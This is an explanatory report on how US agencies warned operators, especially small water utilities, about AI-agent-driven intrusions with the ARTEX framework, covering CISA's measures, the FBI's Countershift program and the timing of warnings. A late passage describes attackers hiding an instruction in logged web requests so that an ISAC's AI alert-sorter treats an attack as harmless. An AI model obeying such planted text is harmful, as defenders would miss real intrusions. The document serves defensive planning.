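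In its December warning, the FBI recommends automatically revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems. In its guide, it more cautiously recommends that organizations begin with narrow, reversible protections and leave any action that could interrupt an essential service to the person responsible for that service, who writes down the conditions in advance. The FBI adds that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial systems. Operators should follow the guide here, because isolating the wrong computer in a plant can stop a pump.

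Defenders can't simply copy attackers. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon cites a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, while a utility has to get its managers, engineers and suppliers to agree on what the software is allowed to switch off at night.

It also needs someone on watch around the clock. That is 168 hours a week, which takes at least five employees once holidays and illness are included. At an assumed cost of $80,000 per employee per year, a utility that serves 3,300 people would pay about $120 per resident annually. If twenty such utilities shared one watch, each would pay about $6 per resident.

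*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes two security executives, Harry Thomas of Frenos and Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, who want the federal government to help fund shared monitoring and regional response teams. Their industry would benefit from that money, but the proposal makes financial sense. Shared monitoring would still need a contact at each plant who knows what can safely be disconnected.

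### What CISA asks operators to do

In its alert, CISA lists ten measures, without ranking them, and urges organizations to take them immediately. The last column is an estimate for a small utility that relies on an outside IT firm.

| Measure | Purpose against a fast attack | For a small utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet | Leaves agents less to find | Cheap; do first |
| Install updates promptly, riskiest first | Closes known weaknesses | Possible in the office, slow in the plant |
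| Use logins that resist phishing | Makes stolen passwords less useful | Cheap |
| Apply least privilege | Limits what a stolen account can reach | Mostly changes to settings |
| Divide the network | Slows movement from office to plant | Needs outside help |
| Store logs in a separate, protected system | Stops an intruder from deleting them | Needs a paid service |
| Watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic | Detects automated break-ins | Hard without a shared watch |
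| Write and rehearse a response plan | Saves time during the attack | Cheap |
| Name people who may take approved, tested containment steps | Removes the wait for permission | Cheap; do first |
| Practice saving evidence | Shows how the intruder got in | Needs outside help |

Most of these recommendations are old. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, told Zurier that this is a strength, because new AI products can't make up for weak basics. The detection advice is the most specific to agents and among the hardest for a small operator to follow.

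### The FBI's Countershift program

On November 30 the FBI also started Countershift, a voluntary 90-day campaign in which all 55 of its field offices take part. It runs until March 1, 2027, and is open to any organization, from large banks to county governments. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, and Constantin describe its six steps:

1. Defend at machine speed: decide in advance which protections act automatically and who can act without waiting.
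2. Secure machine identities: know what each password or key built into software can reach, and how to shut it off.
3. Secure the software you trust: check each update first, and have a way to undo it if it turns out to be malicious.
4. Secure and harness AI: put security controls on the organization's own AI systems.
5. Verify who gets access: look out for attackers who pose as job applicants, employees or vendors.
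6. Operate through disruption: prepare ways to keep services running during an attack.

The third step is in tension with CISA's advice to install updates promptly, because checking takes time. The fourth matters most for operators that use agents. The FBI wrote in its December warning that any internal system that reads untrusted outside text must not be able to make payments, modify records or change settings without a person's approval. This is firmer than much of the spring guidance on agents, but it is still only advice.

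In its guide, the FBI mainly asks people to make decisions early, though Caputo describes the first step as using AI to stop automated break-ins. An operator picks one service, such as a customer portal, and one everyday task, such as paying a bill. It tests two protections it already has, then repeats the task to check that the service still works. One test is to disable a practice account while it is logged in. Blocking new logins may not end an open session, so an intruder could stay connected after staff think the intruder is gone.

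The campaign is also meant to encourage reports. "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others," said Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division. But a company that reports only to the FBI probably gives up the protection from lawsuits that the 2015 sharing law provides.

### When the warnings came

The public record allows a rough reconstruction of how information about these tools reached operators.

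| Date in 2026 | Event | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| July | Developer releases ARTEX | Code-sharing site |
| July 30 | Palo Alto Networks describes a campaign by an AI agent | Company report |
| August or earlier | Attackers begin using ARTEX | |
| September | Canada warns of AI-assisted attacks on industrial controls | Public warning |
| October 8 | Developer withdraws ARTEX after reports of abuse | |
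| October 25 | Canada warns that a group used ARTEX against hundreds of organizations | Public bulletin |
| November 6 | Microsoft describes attacks on financial companies | Company blog |
| November 13 | FBI issues its notice on ARTEX | Public notice |
| By November 25 | NCSC reports the "marked rise" | Blog post |
| November 30 | CISA issues its alert | Website; email the next morning |
| December 5 | FBI publishes 102 addresses | Website |

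The release date is uncertain by a few weeks, since *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August. Even if the first attack was on August 31, the FBI's notice came 74 days later and CISA's alert 91 days later.

Part of that delay is understandable, because investigators first had to notice that separate break-ins involved the same tool. The delay after October 8 is harder to excuse, because reports of abuse were already public. The FBI took another 36 days and CISA took 53. Of the 8,427 ARTEX installations in the count cited by ThreatRoundup, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. An official US warning in mid-October would have reached operators before most of that growth.

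Private companies were quicker. Canada's October 25 bulletin relied on findings about the group that had become public that week, and its November advisory credits those findings to Microsoft. Canada also contacts organizations directly when it learns that someone is targeting them, which is the most useful kind of warning for an operator with no analysts. US agencies may have done the same, or warned ISACs and JCDC members privately, so the publication dates show only when the public could know. CISA's alert doesn't mention the agency's automated exchange, and Gold Eagle isn't meant for attacks in progress.

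The delay reduced the value of technical details more than that of general advice. A recommendation to take a pump controller off the internet is as useful in November as in August, but a malicious address can become useless to defenders within days. The FBI warns that the addresses it published may now belong to harmless services, and its list does not date them individually.

### Whether a small utility could use them

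December 5 was a Saturday, so a water utility with weekday office staff would have seen the FBI's addresses on Monday at the earliest. Someone then had to search the firewall logs for the 102 addresses and investigate any matches before blocking them, as the FBI recommends. An IT firm with many customers can do this for all of them in an afternoon, but a plant operator who also looks after the computers probably can't.

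The utility also needs old records to search. The FBI's guide suggests keeping login records for at least 90 days. A utility that kept them for exactly 90 days and searched them the day CISA's alert appeared could look back only to September 1, so it would miss any break-in during August.

The guide is the easiest of these documents for a small operator to use because it starts with one service and includes questions to ask an IT provider. It also advises organizations to decide who receives government alerts and how quickly those alerts should reach the person who can check the systems. CISA offers infrastructure organizations free scans of their internet-facing systems, and many small utilities would learn more from these scans than from a list of addresses.

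Security specialists disagree about how well the government did. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security spoke favorably of the agencies, comparing them to a weather station. Thomas thought they were late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, Thomas told Zurier, "I want the fourth to hear about it while there's still time to act." In industrial security, one trade site passed on the FBI's notice four days after it came out (gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*). Thomas is right by the standard of a three-hour break-in, because a warning is of little use to a company already under attack.

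### What automation could speed up

CISA's automated exchange could deliver a new address to its participants' firewalls within minutes. Few organizations use it, though, so most small utilities would benefit only if their IT firm or ISAC took part. Automated sharing also spreads mistakes quickly. For example, one of the 102 addresses might now belong to the company that services a pump's software. If an automated feed caused 1,000 utilities to block all 102, those that rely on the company would lose remote support at the same moment.

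A safer feed would search each member's records for the address and alert someone to a match. It would block the address automatically only if several members had recently reported it, and the block would expire after a day or two.

AI could help the ISACs with an earlier step, recognizing that reports from different members describe the same attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that AI companies work with defenders to develop tools that sort and interpret alerts. If an ISAC receives 1,000 alerts a day from its members and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 167 hours. If five of those alerts are real attacks, an AI system that catches all five and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest would pass on about 35 alerts, which take less than six hours to check.

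Six of every seven of those alerts would still be false. This is tolerable if the ISAC's analysts check the alerts before warning anyone. If the ISAC forwarded all 35 to its members every day, small utilities would soon stop reading them. In practice, the system would also miss some real attacks, so analysts should regularly check a sample of what it rejects.

An ISAC's AI system would have another weakness, because it reads text that attackers can influence. An attacker who knows that the victim's logs will end up in a report to the ISAC could hide an instruction in a web request, perhaps to treat the attack as harmless. Under the FBI's rule, such a system shouldn't block addresses or change records without a person's approval. Automatic containment is safer when ordinary software triggers it under fixed rules, for example after 50 failed logins in a minute.

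Sorting alerts within one sector does not reveal an attack that hits hospitals, banks and water utilities at once. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warned in May that agents could attack many sectors at the same time and that organizations that each cover one sector might not cope. They proposed a standard format for alerts about agents and an international exchange to combine signals from AI developers, cloud companies and others. A common format would be fairly cheap and would let ISACs compare reports by computer.

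The exchange would have a large gap because US developers can't see how people use Chinese models, and only the attacker can monitor a downloaded model that runs on the attacker's own computers. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, were the most common in the attackers' ARTEX systems it described. Warnings would therefore still come mainly from the organizations under attack, including small utilities that may not notice a break-in.
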